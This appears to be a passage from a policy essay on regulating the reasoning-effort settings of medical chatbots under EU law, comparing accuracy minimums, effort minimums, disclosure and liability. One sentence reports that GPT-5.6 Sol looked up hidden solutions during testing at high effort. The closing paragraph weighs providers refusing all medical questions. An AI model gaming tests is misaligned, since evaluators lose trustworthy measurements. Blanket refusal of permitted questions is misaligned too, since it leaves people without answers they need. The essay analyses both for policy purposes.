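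Even a foreseen change to one system can make another perform worse. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. An approved update makes the scores more accurate but also shifts them, so the alarm system may get worse even though it has not changed. Raising a chatbot's effort could cause a similar problem in a hospital that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a pharmacist, because the confidence figures may shift too.

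Providers often test a new version by giving it to randomly chosen users and comparing the results. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. A test that gave some chatbot users less reasoning without telling them could therefore be neither exempt nor covered by a regulated route.

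### Changing a service that people already use

EU consumer law already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Under the 2019 Digital Content Directive, a company can change a continuing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it as promised only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason. The company must explain the change clearly and can't charge extra for it. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable notice, and the consumer has 30 days to cancel free of charge. The directive also covers many free services that users pay for with personal data.

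Providers and consumers could dispute whether a lower default effort does more than minor harm. In 2026, Anthropic's users disagreed with the results of its own tests on that question. Consumers also lose the right to cancel if they can keep the unmodified service at no extra cost. A provider could argue that they can if it lowers the default but leaves "high" in the menu, but not if it keeps the label "high" and quietly reduces the reasoning behind it.

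The directive doesn't protect a pharmacy chain, which isn't a consumer and has to rely on its contract. The right to cancel also does little for the man with the antibiotic, because he asked one question and leaving the service afterwards won't give him the warning he missed. In the United States, the main federal tool is the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

### Four tools and one question

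A regulator who wants that warning to reach him could use any of four tools.

| Tool | What the rule might require |
|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | Miss no more than 5% of serious drug interactions |
| Minimum effort | Use high effort for every question about medicines |
| Disclosure | Publish the default effort, the error rate at each level, and any change |
| Liability | Compensate people whom a defective answer injures |

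Suppose, as before, that the chatbot misses a serious interaction 20% of the time when it replies after 3 seconds and 2% of the time when it replies after 90. A minimum accuracy like those in the table rules out the 3-second reply but lets the company comply in the cheapest way, which might be longer reasoning, a better model or a lookup in a drug database.

The minimum has to apply to accuracy on questions where errors are dangerous, though, not to average accuracy. If 1% of questions concern drug interactions and the chatbot gets 99% of the others right, its overall accuracy is 98.8% with the short replies and 99.0% with the long ones. A general minimum of 98% would permit both. The rule also has to limit refusals, or a chatbot could meet it by answering only easy questions.

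A regulator testing compliance can be 95% confident that a chatbot misses fewer than 5% of questions if it gets 59 test questions right in a row. But a chatbot that misses only 2% would fail that test about 70% of the time. A fair test would need several hundred questions and allow a few mistakes.

A minimum effort requirement is easier to write and check, and it would help the man in this example. But it regulates the means instead of the result. In the medical exam tests, one model made more mistakes at high effort, and the most accurate model ran at low effort. A minimum effort requirement would have made the first model less accurate and the second slower, with no guarantee that the second model's answers would improve.

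The rule's unit of measurement is also a problem. If the rule requires "high" effort, each provider decides what "high" means and can change it in the next version. If it counts tokens, a model can meet the quota by repeating itself. If it counts seconds, a slow server can meet it without any additional reasoning.

Disclosure is a small burden and doesn't require the regulator to know the right setting. It probably wouldn't help the man directly, since he is unlikely to read a table of error rates before asking about his tablets. But it could help him indirectly if it led the pharmacy chain to choose a safer setting or a newspaper to report that the chatbot missed one drug interaction in five. The AI Act's instructions for use also work indirectly, since the provider writes them for deployers, not patients.

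Under a liability regime, the company, which knows the model best, chooses the setting and pays damages when a bad choice causes harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. They will have to decide whether bad medical advice from a chatbot is a defect in the software or just information, which the directive doesn't cover.

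Before any of this could help, the man would have to connect his muscle damage to the missing warning. Cooper and colleagues doubt that individual victims of such systems can take on large manufacturers. If one injured person in ten wins compensation, the company pays for a tenth of the harm, which made errors ten times as common in the earlier example. Records of the effort level used for each answer would improve the man's chances. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which should be long enough in a case like his.

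For this query, a minimum accuracy for serious interactions protects the man best, because it works even if he never learns that he was in danger. The other tools can support that minimum. Disclosure would show outsiders whether the company meets it, and liability would give the company a reason to exceed it.

### How a minimum can do harm

The same minimum can hurt the nurse. In the earlier example, a 5-second reply about adrenaline and propranolol was wrong 10% of the time and a 60-second reply 2% of the time. A rule capping errors at 5% would forbid the fast reply, and so would a rule requiring a minute of reasoning.

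If a wrong answer is as bad for the nurse's patient as a five-minute delay, the expected harm of the fast reply equals 35 seconds of delay, 5 from the wait and 30 from the risk of error. The expected harm of the slow reply equals 66 seconds of delay, so either rule would nearly double the expected harm. If an error is as bad as a day's wait for the parent whose daughter hasn't yet taken the first tablet, either rule would cut the expected harm from the equivalent of about two hours and 24 minutes of delay to half an hour.

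A standard for emergencies should count a late answer as wrong. It might require the right first instruction to appear within five seconds in 99% of test cases. A company could meet this with a fixed message telling people to call for help. The standard would also have to test accuracy and speed on the same cases, because the answers that arrive late may be the valuable ones.

Somebody still has to recognise the emergency, and no system for doing so is perfect. A regulator who sets a high minimum for medical questions should therefore let staff override it, as a hospital can with its own minimum.

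### A test at one setting, a product at another

All these standards depend on tests, and each test measures performance only at the setting used. Suppose assessors test a chatbot at high effort and find that it misses 2% of interactions. In everyday use, the default sends 70% of similar questions to low effort, where the chatbot misses 20%. Overall, the product then misses 14.6%, about seven times the 2% given in its instructions.

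This can happen without dishonesty. A development team may test at high effort to find out what the model can do, while a product team chooses medium effort because customers dislike waiting. Token caps, time limits and busy servers can widen the gap further. The European Commission's text of Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy for which the provider tested the system and "which can be expected". If the product runs at a different effort level from the test, the tested accuracy and the expected accuracy are different numbers.

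An assessor should therefore record the model version, effort level, token cap, time limit and server load. The provider should report how many real questions run at each effort level. With those figures, the assessor could have calculated the 14.6% before the product went on sale.

Testing a model only at its usual effort setting can miss dangerous behaviour, because behaviour can change sharply with effort, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol looked up hidden solutions. Evaluators should include the highest setting that any customer can select, but they can't assume it is always the worst. Testing every level costs more, although for short medical questions the main expense is paying the pharmacist who marks the answers.

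### Slow rules, fast models and general-purpose chatbots

Rules for AI take years to write, while a provider can change a default in an afternoon. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission released its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026, after missing an initial deadline in February. Legislators also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because standards were late. A law that specified an effort level would probably be out of date before it took effect.

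This is a good argument against requiring a minimum effort, but a weak one against requiring a minimum accuracy. Muscle damage from simvastatin is equally serious whichever model missed the drug interaction, so a limit on missed interactions can outlast many generations of models. Faster chips also make the limit easier to meet without a long wait. Advance approval of changes deals with much of the remaining problem, because the regulator reviews the test once and the company can repeat it for each new version.

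Regulators can also be too cautious. Cooper and colleagues note that critics often attack the FDA for delaying products with known benefits while it looks for risks that may not exist. An official who approves a harmful chatbot can expect complaints, but the people a forbidden one would have helped are hard to identify. Regulators may therefore notice mistakes more than delays, whereas providers tend to do the opposite. Publishing the expected harm from both waiting and errors would at least make that bias easier to see.

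The hardest objection concerns general-purpose use. A regulator can test a pharmacy chatbot on pharmacy questions, but nobody can test a general chatbot on everything people might ask. CERRE explains that such systems usually have no initial assessment to judge a change against. It also describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which some personnel officers then use to compare job applicants. If that made the company a provider of a high-risk system, many ordinary employers would take on duties meant for AI developers.

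A workable reply is to regulate the services that companies build or advertise for a serious purpose, and to rely on disclosure, consumer law and liability for the rest, since those apply whatever the system is for. The man with the antibiotic would then have less protection if he asked a general chatbot instead of the pharmacy's. A regulator could extend the minimum for drug questions to any chatbot that answers many of them, a number the provider can estimate from its own traffic.

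Some providers might respond by refusing all medical questions. Suppose the people they turn away either ask a pharmacist, who catches 98% of interactions, or take both drugs without asking anyone. The 3-second reply catches 80% of interactions, so refusing would protect people better only if more than about four in five of those turned away asked the pharmacist.
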